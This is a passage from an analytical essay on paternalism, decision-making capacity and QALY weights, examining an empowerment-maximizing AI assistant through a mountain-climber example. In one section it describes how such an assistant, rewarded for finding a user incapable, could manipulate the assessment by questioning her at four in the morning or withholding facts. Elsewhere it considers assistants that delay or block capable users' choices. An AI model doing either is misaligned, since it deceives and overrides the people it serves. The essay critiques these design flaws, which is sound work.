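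He can still oppose slavery contracts for reasons other than the slave's own good, because enforcing one would require the state to hunt down runaways, return them in irons and prosecute anyone who helped them. These reasons don't apply to an ordinary climb, which requires no such coercion.

Feinberg's view can hold people to earlier choices after they change their minds. He discusses an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian socialist signs away the estates he will inherit and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the gift, whatever he says. Years later he has lost his ideals and begs her to release him. Feinberg says the promise still binds her, although she might rightly break it out of pity if keeping it would cause him severe and permanent misery.

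Suppose the climber told her assistant never to call a rescue team, and now lies on a ledge with a broken leg, pleading for one. Feinberg could argue for leaving her there, because pain has made her present wish less voluntary than her earlier one, or for calling the team, because abandoning her would be too inhumane. Mill doubted that any promise, except perhaps one about money, should leave a person with no liberty to take it back, so on his view the assistant should call the team.

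The legal scholar Donald Regan suggests a way to defend protecting people without paternalism. A motorcyclist who is injured while riding without a helmet may become so much more careful that she is, in the relevant respect, a different person. Making the earlier rider wear a helmet would then protect someone else. Feinberg replies that she keeps her name, her marriage and her debts, and that it is more honest to admit that the rule protects her from herself. Regan's argument also fits injury better than death, since a rider who dies has no later self to protect.

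### Dependants and addiction

The harm principle allows society to intervene when a person's choices endanger others, and critics told Mill that dangerous choices always do. He accepted that people who harm themselves often hurt those close to them. But he thought society could intervene only when someone violated a definite obligation to others, or caused them definite damage or a definite risk of it. He wrote that nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. A man who drinks away the money his family needs has wronged them, and he would have wronged them just as much by investing it prudently.

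Feinberg also gives the example of a bachelor who works hard all day and drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening. His colleagues may be sad for him, and he may do less for the economy than he could, but Feinberg thinks these effects are so indirect that whether to drink is still the man's own decision.

By this test, a climber with two small children differs from one without because her children have a claim to support. She might meet that claim with life insurance and a willing guardian. If she can't, others may have a non-paternalistic reason to stop her. Mill doesn't say how large a risk to dependants has to be, and a parent who commutes by motorcycle also puts her children's support at some risk. An assistant that maximizes only the climber's own empowerment doesn't account for the children's claim, so it gives her no more reason to stay at home than it would give a climber without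 children.

Addiction makes it harder to say what a person has chosen. Feinberg describes an alcoholic who wants to refuse another drink but finds himself accepting when his host brings the bottle. Nothing outside him prevents a refusal, so his option to act is open, but his option to choose is closed. Empowerment in its original form measures only the option to act. Taking the glass and leaving it count as two possible outcomes, so his empowerment is one bit even if he is unable to choose to leave it.

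If a man asks his host beforehand to serve him only two drinks, whatever he says later, Feinberg would have the host refuse his pleas for a third, because the earlier request expresses more truly what the man wants. An AI assistant could also hold him to such a request without violating his sovereignty.

Mill was more reluctant to act on a drinker's behalf without such a request. He thought that taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get differed from prohibition only in degree, and that limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation treated workers like children. But he accepted restrictions on sellers, because they profit from excess. By that reasoning, an assistant could more easily justify blocking a casino's messages to a gambler than blocking the gambler's bets. Neither Mill nor Feinberg would let an assistant stop a man who, when sober, knows what drink is doing to him and still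 prefers to keep drinking.

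## The case for intervening only in choices that are not fully voluntary

Soft paternalists base their case on Mill's example of a traveler about to cross a damaged bridge, whom passers-by may hold back only until he knows about the danger. Govert den Hartogh explains in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2015) that Feinberg denied this is paternalism at all. The traveler doesn't want to fall into the canyon, so whoever grabs his arm helps him do what he really wants.

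Den Hartogh considers the bridge an unusually easy case. The traveler has no stake in believing that the bridge is sound, so he will change his mind when he sees the evidence, and his annoyance will soon pass. But a woman with dementia whose family no longer lets her cook or spend her own money will feel that they have stopped treating her as an equal. Even if they are right to interfere, no explanation is likely to change her mind.

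An assistant can find out whether its user is like the traveler by telling her why the car won't start. If she reads the forecast and cancels the trip, the assistant need not do anything more. If she still wants to go, she may have made an informed choice, or she may be unable to take in what the assistant told her. The assistant needs a standard for telling these two possibilities apart.

### Voluntary enough

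Feinberg ranks choices on a scale of voluntariness. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists what makes a choice less voluntary: threats, a mistake about an important fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, bad reasoning, and a failure to think the matter over. The climber's choice would rank low if her partner had threatened to leave her unless she came, or if she had read last week's forecast by mistake.

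Hardly anyone chooses calmly and with all the facts, so Feinberg requires only that a choice be voluntary enough. The larger and harder to undo the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. The climber may buy an expensive jacket after two glasses of wine, because she can return it, but the assistant may refuse to drive her to an ice face until morning.

Feinberg considers only how voluntary a choice is when the person makes it. Arneson illustrates this with young adults who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. If they choose voluntarily enough, a soft paternalist would not treat their later regret as a reason to stop them, because each person has authority over her own future. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would count the years of life lost to smoking as a reason to overrule them.

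Arneson also defends a stricter form of anti-paternalism, which he thinks Feinberg dismisses too quickly. Its proponents would protect any choice that a competent adult makes without coercion, even a poorly considered one. Arneson points out that a taste for impetuous decisions can be part of someone's settled character. A climber who has always picked her route at the trailhead, and likes doing so, is not acting out of character when she decides in a minute. Haste seems to be stronger evidence that a choice is not fully voluntary when the person usually takes her time.

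Feinberg's rule sets no numerical threshold for how voluntary a choice must be. Because death is the gravest harm and is irreversible, an assistant following the rule would apply its strictest standard to every choice that could be fatal. A designer could set that standard so high that no user would meet it.

### The test in England's Mental Capacity Act

In English law, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* limits what an evaluator may demand by presuming that everyone has decision-making capacity until someone establishes otherwise. A person counts as unable to make a decision if she fails at any one of four things: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it, or communicating her decision. Nobody may conclude that she is unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her. Whoever doubts her capacity must show that she more likely than not lacks it,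 and her age, appearance or medical condition alone cannot establish this.

An unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity, so the climber's choice of a route that kills one person in 200 is not enough to show that she cannot decide for herself.

An evaluator may still look at the decision and ask the person about her reasons. Some ethicists would test only whether she can generally make choices of that kind. Den Hartogh rejects this because the choice she faces may differ from others of its kind in a way that leaves her unable to make it competently. For example, a woman might plan every other expedition sensibly but be unable to think clearly about the mountain where her brother died.

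Capacity also depends on the decision. Someone with dementia may be able to choose her meals but not manage her savings, so an assistant cannot test its user once and apply the result to every decision.

The capacity test leaves out some things that Feinberg counts against voluntariness. A climber who has misread the forecast is capable of understanding it, and one whose partner threatens her may be able to weigh the danger. Both could have capacity, although neither is choosing fully voluntarily. An assistant that relied on the test alone would drive them both to the mountain.

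In *Decision-Making Capacity*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hawkins and Charland (2020) describe a further requirement that most writers accept, which they call appreciation. The person must believe that the information applies to her. A climber who can recite the death rate but is certain that avalanches happen only to other people would fail. Applied strictly, this requirement would disqualify many healthy people, since the optimism that Conly describes is so common. Hawkins and Charland warn that mistakes in either direction are moral failures, whether we fail to protect someone who lacks capacity or take away the power of someone who has it to direct her own life.

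### The sliding scale

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the level of ability a person needs to make her own decision should rise with the risk. A patient would need only modest understanding to accept a safe operation that will save her life, but much more to refuse it. They acknowledged the odd result that the same patient could be competent to accept the operation and, at the same time, incompetent to refuse it.

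The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected that a person's ability to choose between two options cannot depend on which one she picks. Den Hartogh thinks he is partly right. Finding that a person has capacity means that her decision settles the matter, and it cannot do so if it counts only when she gives the approved answer. A patient who cannot validly refuse treatment cannot validly accept it either, so doctors need a representative's consent even if she changes her mind and agrees. But a choice that includes a deadly option is a different task from a choice between mild ones, and Wicclair's argument doesn't rule out requiring more ability for it.

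The same point gives a way to check an assistant's judgment. If the assistant finds that the climber lacks the capacity to choose between climbing and staying at home, it should still doubt her capacity when she agrees to stay. If it stops doubting her once she agrees, it was judging her choice rather than her capacity.

A more practical objection is that the sliding scale lets evaluators disqualify any choice they dislike. An evaluator who thinks climbing is pointless will see its danger but no benefit, raise the standard, and report that the climber fails to meet it. The report will look like a measurement of her abilities. Doctors already tend to question the capacity of patients who refuse treatment but not of those who accept it. Den Hartogh defends this habit by arguing that testing everybody would be even more paternalistic, but it means that only people who disagree with their doctors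 risk failing.

Den Hartogh concedes that the sliding scale tends to hide paternalism. He proposes weighing four things openly: the harm, the importance of the choice to the person's own values, the damage to her autonomy if others overrule it, and her ability to decide. A doctor who overrules a fairly able patient because the harm is enormous would then have to admit doing so. But this approach gives up the soft paternalist's central rule, the sharp line between soft and hard paternalism, so even a capable climber could be overruled if the danger were great enough.

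Other bioethicists would keep the required level of ability fixed and ask for clearer evidence of it when more is at stake. An evaluator who dislikes mountaineering could then question the climber for longer but could not require more ability. This seems the better rule for an assistant, although it fits poorly with English law, under which whoever doubts a person's ability has to produce the evidence.

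A sliding scale, which requires greater decision-making capacity for riskier choices, would work especially badly if the assistant measured harm in lost empowerment. A 25-year-old climber has more years to lose than a 70-year-old, so she would need greater decision-making capacity for the assistant to let her choose the same route. The assistant's objective would then set the standard that was supposed to limit when it intervenes.

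### Informing, delaying and asking again

Suppose the climber asks for the car at nine in the evening. The assistant reads her the forecast and the route's accident record, then asks what would make her turn back. Her answer shows whether she has understood, remembered and weighed what she heard. If she has been drinking, the assistant waits until morning. If her messages show that her partner is pressing her to go, more information or a delay won't help much, and the assistant has to ask her in private whether she wants to go. If it finds none of these problems, it starts the car.

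Making a climber wait also interferes with her choice. Good winter weather may last a single day, so a two-day delay can amount to a ban. Arneson argues that when a person's good is at great risk and the interference is slight, insisting on her right against paternalism is "fanaticism." His argument would allow an hour's delay even for a climber who has thought everything through. A strict soft paternalist can justify that delay only while there is real doubt about whether her choice is voluntary.

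Heitzig and Potham have worked out how often a robot should ask again. In their example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and each of her answers is wrong with probability ε. The robot commits itself to obey after k matching answers in a row, meaning the order and k − 1 confirmations. If an answer doesn't match, they start over. Each answer takes time, which she discounts by a factor γ. Her prospect of getting what she wants is then

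γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

The numerator covers the case in which all k answers are right. The last bracket is the probability that the answers conflict and the exchange begins again. With γ = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Matching answers required | Confirmations | Chance of carrying out the wrong order | Average number of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
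| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.015% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The best number of matching answers is two, so the robot asks for one confirmation. Heitzig and Potham wrote in their 2025 paper that with the same numbers the robot would "ask back twice," but the later proof gives one confirmation. Asking for two would score nearly as well.

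A more patient person gets more questions. At γ = 0.9999, the robot would require four matching answers. As the error rate increases, the required number first rises and then falls, because an unreliable person often fails to confirm a correct order. By the formula, someone who is wrong 30% of the time has to confirm twice, but someone who is wrong 48% of the time, whose answers are nearly random, has to confirm only once. Repeated questions catch slips, but they are a poor substitute for a capacity test because the robot asks less often when a person's capacity is most in doubt.

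### Whether a far-sighted robot would ever stop asking

The robot in that example ignores the future. If A is fatal, a robot that looks ahead has to count what follows.

Suppose the climber has firmly decided to die and confirms this every time she is asked. Suppose also that she can attain 100 other goals, that the settings ξ, η and ρ in Heitzig and Potham's long-term formula are all 1, and that she and the robot both use a discount factor of 0.99. Each step of her life then carries a penalty of 0.01, and each step after her death carries a penalty of 1. The discounted penalties add up to 1 if the robot never obeys and to 100 if it obeys at once.

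The robot might instead promise to obey after k requests. Until then, the promise adds to her power, because death has become one more goal she can attain. But a goal that lies k steps away counts for less, and so does the loss that follows it. The promise adds at most about 0.01 × 0.99ᵏ to her power, while her death reduces it by 99 × 0.99ᵏ. For any k, the loss is at least about 10,000 times the gain, so the robot never benefits from making this promise.

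The result changes a little if she doesn't discount the future at all. The robot would then gain by promising to obey after more than about 900 requests. But when the last request came, it would still score far better by breaking its word, so she could rely on the promise only if the robot couldn't break it.

An assistant that only adds up bits would also keep asking, since each question keeps her alive for another step. Heitzig and Potham found that a more patient robot asks more often, and they note that delaying an irreversible act preserves a person's power to decide. When the act is fatal and the robot looks far enough ahead, it always has this reason to ask again.

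Confirmation does help with accidents. For the pill that causes a permanent coma, the robot's limit on the chance that the person takes it was about one in a million per step. If she orders or confirms by mistake one time in ten, and her mistakes are independent, the chance of six in a row is one in a million. A robot that required an order and five confirmations might therefore offer the pill to someone it was sure would never want it. But the limit also covers deliberate use, and extra questions don't make a person who wants the pill less likely to confirm.

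The robot would also delay the climber's ordinary expeditions, because a risk of one in 200 is far above what it accepts. It would keep asking questions until the weather changed. A designer who wants the robot to eventually stop intervening has to set the maximum number of questions and the longest delay as fixed limits, outside the quantity it maximizes.

### Who checks the finding

A designer could add the soft paternalist's rule to an empowerment-maximizing assistant, so that it may block a dangerous choice only after finding that the user lacks capacity. But the objective would then reward the assistant for finding incapacity, whether or not the finding is correct. On the five-week expedition, the user has a one in 200 chance of dying and losing forty years at 10 bits, which is an expected loss of 2 bit-years, against a gain of 0.19 from going. If the assistant finds that she lacks capacity,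 it can keep her at home and raise her expected empowerment by about 1.8 bit-years.

The assistant could also cause her to fail the assessment, because it chooses when to question her, how to phrase the questions and which facts to mention. If it wakes her at four in the morning, she will weigh her options badly, and if it doesn't mention the new snow, she will be misinformed. The Act requires an evaluator to help a person decide before judging her unable to, but an assistant that gains when she fails has a reason not to help.

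Heitzig and Potham warn of a related problem, that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, particularly of how people behave, and so lead to wishful thinking. In their own design, the convenient error would probably be to overestimate people. The robot scores better if it believes that its user is steady and will never misuse what it gives her, so it might hand out dangerous things too freely. A rule that allows interference only with incapable people would instead reward the robot for underestimating people.

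Human evaluators can be biased too, and Hawkins and Charland observe that a clinician's assessment typically has legal authority unless someone challenges it in court. English practice adds some outside checks. According to East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a specially trained advocate must take part when someone who lacks capacity and has no family or friends faces serious medical treatment, more than 28 days in hospital or more than eight weeks in a care home. Relatives and others can use a complaints process.

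These checks suit decisions that take weeks. Nobody will appoint an advocate between five in the morning, when the car won't start, and noon, when the snow softens. Any later reviewer would also rely largely on the assistant's own record of what the climber said. Judges who order psychiatric detention and doctors who assess requests for assisted dying make similar findings, but the person they assess can usually bring in her own witness.

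It would be better to have the test run by a separate evaluator, human or machine, whose rating doesn't depend on whether the climber goes. The evaluator could read her reasoning without seeing her final decision, so that dislike of the decision could not affect the result. But if den Hartogh is right that the particular decision sometimes explains why a person fails, hiding it could make the evaluator miss the failure. This would be most likely with someone like the woman whose brother died on the mountain, because she reasons well about everything else.

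Even an unbiased evaluator would make many mistakes, because most people who want to do something dangerous are capable of deciding. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users who ask to go lack capacity, and a test fails 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would fail 18 people who lack capacity and 98 who have it, so someone who failed would have about a 16% chance of lacking capacity, well below the "more likely than not" standard in English law. A failed test would give the assistant a good reason to call someone who knows the climber, but not to keep the car off for the day.

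## Length of life against quality of life

When a patient can't decide for herself, someone else has to judge whether an operation that might kill her is worth the better life it might bring. That judgment depends on how much length of life is worth trading for quality. Health economists estimate this by asking people what they would give up to be healthy. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would instead calculate it from empowerment, measured in bits, and would apply it even to people who can decide for themselves.

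### What people would give up for better health

Economists rate states of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by its weight on that scale. Ten years at a weight of 0.6 come to 6 QALYs. A treatment that raises the weight to 0.8 for those ten years adds 2 QALYs. If it costs £60,000, that is £30,000 per QALY.

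*Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration*, a review of research on an eye disease, describes two ways of finding the weights. In a time trade-off, a person says how many of her remaining years she would give up for full health. If she finds 6 healthy years as good as 10 years with her condition, its weight is 6/10 = 0.6. In a standard gamble, she imagines a treatment that will either cure her or kill her at once, and names the highest risk of death she would accept. If she would accept 20%, the weight is 0.8, because life with the condition is as good to her as an 80% chance of full health.

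The answers to both questions depend on more than health. Someone who cares little about her distant future readily gives up years at the end of her life, so a time trade-off makes her condition look worse than she finds it. Someone who dreads gambling with her life accepts little risk even when her condition is bad, so a standard gamble makes it look better than she finds it. Multiplying a weight by years, like summing bit-years, also assumes that the tenth year in a state is as good as the first. *Mapping EQ-5D utilities to GBD 2010 and GBD 2013 disability weights* cites studies in which people found poor health more intolerable the longer it lasted.

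Economists use the value of a statistical life to weigh small risks of death, not to set a sum for which someone would agree to die. The Salata Institute at Harvard explains that the figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $117 to remove a risk of one in 100,000. Together they would pay $11.7 million to save, on average, one life. Economists also infer the figure from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs and from the risks that people run for convenience. If a driver speeds to save ten minutes, which she values at $5, and adds a one in two million risk of dying, she values a statistical life at no more than $10 million.

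Until recently, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a statistical life at about $11.7 million, according to an opinion column in Fortune (2026). If that figure still held for a risk as large as the climber's one in 200, the danger of her expedition would be valued at $58,500. If she goes anyway, either the mountain is worth that much to her or she minds danger less than the average person does. The average doesn't show which is true, and an assistant that relied on it would be applying other people's attitude to danger to her life.

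### An operation the patient did not ask for

Adding up bits of empowerment also implies an answer to the standard gamble. Suppose an injury has left a man with 5 bits, and an operation would restore him to 10 for the rest of his life if he survived it. An assistant that does this compares 5 with (1 − p) × 10, where p is the risk of death. The two are equal at p = 50%, so the assistant favors the operation if the risk is lower.

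The inequality-averse formula of Heitzig and Potham gives a much lower limit. With its three settings at 1, the man's penalty per step is 1/32 now, 1/1,024 after a successful operation and 1 if he dies. The break-even condition is

(1 − p) / 1,024 + p = 1 / 32

which gives p = 31/1,023, or about 3%. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham used in their 2025 experiment, the limit is about 2.2%.

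Subtracting the break-even risk from 1 gives the weight each formula puts on a year of impaired life. A time trade-off without discounting gives the same weights.

| Bits now, if full health is 10 | Weight under a plain sum | Weight under Heitzig and Potham's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these weights depends on what the man thinks of his life. He may have lived with the injury for twenty years, be happily married and not want to risk what he has. An assistant that uses the plain sum would still prefer an operation that kills 45 patients in 100, because it expects 5.5 bits with surgery and 5 without. Instead of protecting him, it would expose him to a danger he wants to avoid. Heitzig and Potham's robot would also prefer the operation if it killed fewer than 3 patients in 100.

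Designers' choices greatly affect these limits. The break-even risk is 41% if the product of Heitzig and Potham's three settings is 0.1, and 0.1% if it is 2. Dividing outcomes more finely also lowers the limits. With 20 bits for full health and 15 for the injured man, the break-even risk is only 25% under the plain sum and about 0.003% under the inequality-averse formula. A patient could fairly complain that a programmer's decision about how finely to divide outcomes had set the value of his remaining years.

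The assistant might find a safer way to raise his score, such as building him a computer interface that restored him to 9 bits. Under the plain sum, it would then accept a risk of at most 10% to restore the last bit. This makes the forced operation less likely in practice, but it doesn't give his refusal any weight. In ordinary medicine, a capable patient's refusal is final, regardless of the calculated benefit.

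### Pain that leaves control intact

The EQ-5D, a questionnaire that health economists use in many countries, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The first three concern what a person can do, so a count of bits would register them at least roughly. The other two concern how she feels. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that when people in England were asked to value the possible answers, pain, which empowerment doesn't measure, lowered the weight more than any other problem did.

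Suppose a woman is in severe pain every day but can still walk, work and manage her money, so she still has 10 bits of empowerment. She would accept a 5% risk of death for an operation that ended the pain. The operation adds no bits, so an empowerment-maximizing assistant would oppose it even if it killed only one patient in 100,000, although the same assistant would press surgery on the contented man. It would also have a reason to withhold a strong painkiller that made her drowsy in the afternoons.

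Pain, like the suffering that confinement causes, lowers the score only when it reduces what a person can do, for example by making it harder to work, travel or concentrate. Heitzig and Potham's measure could also fall when pain makes a person's choices more erratic, but not when the person stays capable despite the pain.

Heitzig and Potham's measure counts the goals a person can attain, including freedom from pain. It covers every condition that someone might conceivably want, regardless of how likely she is to want it. If a pump lets her switch her pain off and on, and she can combine either setting with everything else she can do, it doubles her attainable goals and adds one bit. A switch for her reading lamp adds one bit too. A permanent cure adds nothing, because each pain-free outcome she gains replaces a painful one.

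One possible remedy they mention is to weight the goals by the robot's changing estimate of what the person wants. The robot would soon learn that she doesn't want to be in pain, but it would need a model of her wishes after all.

### States worse than dead

QALY weights can fall below zero. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, explain how interviewers found such weights in the UK survey of the 1990s by offering a choice between dying immediately and spending some time in the bad state followed by full health. If a respondent finds death exactly as good as six years in the state followed by four healthy years, then 6w + 4 = 0, and the weight w is −0.67. If she finds death exactly as good as one year in the state followed by nine healthy ones, the weight is −9. A few extreme answers could therefore dominate an average unless analysts compressed the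 scores.

Newer surveys put the healthy years at the beginning. A respondent compares ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state with fewer healthy years and then death. If she would be as content with five healthy years, the weight w of the bad state satisfies 10 + 10w = 5, so w = −0.5. The lowest weight possible on this question is −1, which she gives if she would rather die at once than live all twenty years.

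The results vary widely between surveys. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that 84 of the 243 states in the older questionnaire had negative weights in the UK, while only 159 of 3,125 did in a later set for England. The worst possible state scored −0.594 in the older UK set and −0.285 in the English one (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026, *EQ-5D population norms for England*), and −0.567 in a new UK set. For Germany, *Predicting EQ-5D-5L crosswalk from the PROMIS-29 profile* gives −0.205, while *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life* uses a scale that goes down to −0.661. The score of the worst state depends heavily on the questions and the statistical model. But every one of these surveys found states that the public considers worse than death, and a count of bits can't represent them because it can't be negative.

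People living in health states that the public rates as worse than dead often disagree with that rating. Bernfort and colleagues sent questionnaires to 10,000 Swedes aged 65 and over, and 6,611 gave valid answers. By the UK weights, 115 of them were in states worse than dead. About 45% of these 115 said they were happy or fairly happy, and 46% called their lives at least quite satisfactory. The group was small, and these answers don't show what someone would give up for a cure. Still, it is hard to believe that most of those who called their lives satisfactory would rather have been dead.

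This mismatch underlies part of the disability critique of QALYs. Suppose a treatment gives ten more years of life to a disabled woman with a weight of 0.6 and to a man in full health. It yields 6 QALYs for her and 10 for him, so keeping her alive looks like worse value for money. If her weight were −0.1, ten more years would count as a loss of 1 QALY, even if she were glad to have them. The health economist Paul Schneider discusses these implications in *The QALY is ableist*, an article in his thesis, *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*.

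The first objection also applies to a plain sum of bits, which would favor saving the man too. The second does not, because no life scores below death. An assistant that maximized QALYs with the public's weights would have a reason to let a contented patient die if the questionnaire put her below zero, while one that maximized her empowerment would not. But because empowerment can't fall below zero, it also can't reflect that someone else finds life unbearable, which matters most when a patient asks to die.

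Some economists would like to avoid comparing health states with death. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organization, argues that QALY gains can be calculated without dividing health states into those better and worse than being dead. That seems right for a treatment that only improves health, since the gain is the difference between two weights. The method wouldn't help an assistant decide whether to start the climber's car, because one possible result is her death.

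### How officials set the rate

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which medicines to pay for. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the weights for states of health should be based on choices made by a representative sample of the UK public. Cheng and colleagues report that NICE has used the new UK value set since August 27, 2026. According to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, researchers developed that set by interviewing 1,200 adults in 2023, mostly by video call, who each valued ten states of health with the time trade-off.

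Changing the weights can substantially change a medicine's cost per QALY. When researchers recalculated 39 past decisions for NICE with the new weights, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines and rose by a median of 59% for non-cancer medicines that improve health without lengthening life, such as treatments for migraine and psoriasis. NICE's normal limit is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from a range of £20,000 to £30,000. A 59% rise would take a migraine drug with unchanged effects from £25,000 per QALY to almost £40,000, which is above the new limit.

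Both effects occur because the new set generally values life in poor health more highly than the old one did, which is why it raised total QALYs in every case, with and without the treatment. As a result, an extra year with an illness counts for more and relief from the illness counts for less. NICE acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because their treatments may look like worse value.

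Any single scale of this kind therefore disadvantages disabled people, because a low weight on life with a disability makes their lives look less worth extending, while a high weight makes their treatment look less worth funding. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the man with 5 bits an extremely high weight of 0.97, so he has almost the same claim to rescue as a healthy man, which answers the first part of the disability critique. But a year in which a safe operation restores him to 10 bits is worth only 0.03 more than a year without it.

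In England, the public sets the exchange rate between length and quality of life through surveys, but NICE's committees can multiply the gain in QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 if a condition takes away a large part of the healthy life patients could otherwise expect. Ministers decide how much a QALY may cost. Samantha Roberts, the chief executive of NICE, has defended leaving that decision to them on the ground that general taxation pays for the service.

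Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported in January that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would no longer put a monetary value on the lives saved by cutting fine particles and ozone. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the EPA thought its earlier figures conveyed more certainty than was warranted. The agency said it would stop putting monetary values on health benefits while it considered alternatives, but would still calculate the reductions in emissions.

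The *Fortune* column described the result as valuing a life at zero. The EPA didn't adopt that figure, but benefits with no dollar value can easily drop out when officials compare them with costs in dollars. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* replies that regulators have always worked with uncertain estimates. The Salata Institute points out that knowing a benefit lies between $500 million and $1 billion is more useful than knowing nothing about its size. The designers of an empowerment-maximizing assistant face the same objection over pain. Leaving pain out of the objective gives it a weight of zero, even though they may have good reasons not to put a number on it.

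### Patients and the public

NICE asks the general public to rate health states that most of them have never experienced, while Swedish guidelines prefer ratings from people who have lived in the state. The choice can change the weight considerably. In *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States*, members of the British public gave worsening advanced cancer a weight of 0.30, while patients in a separate trial had given it 0.56. However, the trial had recruited only patients who responded well to chemotherapy, and it measured their health differently.

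*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* separates two questions that such comparisons mix up, namely whose values researchers collect and whether the people they ask rate their own state or an imagined one. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a paper on dementia, describes a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical states. When patients rated their own state and the public rated a hypothetical one, patients gave higher values. This suggests that ratings depend less on whether people are ill than on whether they are living in the state they rate. Patients may have adapted to their state, or they may know things about it that a short description leaves out.

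Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most of the gap between patients' judgments and other people's comes from the methods of measurement. If they are right, an assistant could rely on a healthy person's judgment of a state she hasn't experienced, as long as the method of asking is sound. If the gap exists because patients adapt to their condition, a climber who says she would rather die than be paralyzed may be wrong about how she would feel. The assistant should then tell her what paralyzed people report about their lives.

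*Whom should we ask?*, a review of this dispute, found 82 articles with arguments for one side or the other. Supporters of the public's ratings often argue that taxpayers fund health care, so their preferences should decide how to spend the money. That argument is reasonable for NICE, but it hardly applies to an assistant that serves one person and spends no public money when it starts her car. Supporters of patients' ratings argue that only people in a health state know what it is like. This argument does apply to her, and it favors her own rating over both the public's average and a formula that uses nobody's ratings.

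### Measuring capabilities instead of preferences

People's contentment may not be a safe guide either. Amartya Sen worried that people with few opportunities learn to expect little and then report that they are satisfied. In his capability approach, he therefore focused on what people are able to do and be. Heitzig and Potham say this approach inspired their measure, so it is useful to compare the measure with the questionnaires that other researchers derived from the same approach.

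The ICECAP questionnaires are the best-known of these capability measures. The adult version asks how far a person is able to have stability, attachment to other people, independence, achievement and enjoyment. Its scale runs from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability. Like empowerment, it therefore has no negative values, and a dead person, who has no capabilities, would score 0. The floor at zero is thus a general feature of measures that count only what people can do and be, whether or not they use information theory.

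ICECAP and empowerment count different capabilities. ICECAP's question about independence is the closest to empowerment, but it is only one of five. A woman who can do everything except enjoy her life would have high empowerment but lose points on ICECAP's question about enjoyment, and pain that spoiled her pleasures would lower her score on the same question. The weights for the five answers again come from a survey of the public, which again raises the question of whose valuation counts.

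Heitzig and Potham avoid using a list of basic capabilities because, as they note, people who compile such lists find it hard to agree on what belongs on them. They prefer information that a robot could get from the structure of its model, such as which actions lead to which states. This choice means they don't have to argue about whether enjoyment is a basic capability, but it is also why their robot gives a pain pump and a lamp switch the same value.

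### What would settle the question

Experiments could test part of the dispute. Researchers could estimate the bits of people with paralysis, chronic pain, blindness and other conditions, and have each person answer time trade-off and standard gamble questions about their own life. If people with half of their former bits typically accepted a 50% risk of death for a cure, the plain sum would be a fair predictor. If they accepted 3%, Heitzig and Potham's settings would do better. The researchers would have to decide how finely to divide outcomes before seeing the answers. Otherwise they could adjust the division until the bits fitted.

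The most informative test would involve people who are in pain but have kept their abilities. Both formulas imply that these people would accept no risk for relief. If a substantial number would accept even a 1% risk, no choice of settings could repair the formulas, because every setting gives a zero gain the same value.

Researchers could also usefully ask the same people the same questions before and after an injury or a recovery. The sarcoma figures can't separate adaptation from differences in method, because different people answered different questions. Keeping the people and the questions the same would show how well people can predict their own ratings of a state they fear, and so how much an assistant should trust their forecasts.

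A person doesn't have to accept the typical answer in a survey. If 90 patients in 100 would risk a 20% chance of death for a cure, the other ten still have their own reasons to refuse. An answer in an interview also isn't consent. A woman who says in a thought experiment that she would accept a 20% risk of death hasn't agreed to an actual operation. An estimate of a capable person's exchange rate between length and quality of life can help an assistant decide which treatments to mention and how strongly to recommend them, but the decision remains hers.

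An estimate matters more when she is unconscious or can no longer weigh the options. The best evidence is what she said about such states when she was able to, followed by what people close to her know about her values. The public's average is a reasonable guess about a stranger who left no such evidence. Her doctors and family would want to know what she would be able to do after each treatment, and the bits could help describe that, but they don't measure what that life would be worth to her.

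## Choices at the end of life

Some patients make choices that will probably end their lives sooner. They may refuse a treatment that keeps them alive, give up a last round of chemotherapy to spend their remaining months at home, or ask a doctor to help them die. The law in most countries protects the right to refuse treatment, lets patients and their doctors decide whether to choose comfort over chemotherapy, and forbids doctors from helping patients die. An empowerment-maximizing assistant has no reason to make these distinctions, because it adds up the bits of empowerment a patient would have on each path and favors the larger total.

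### Refusing treatment

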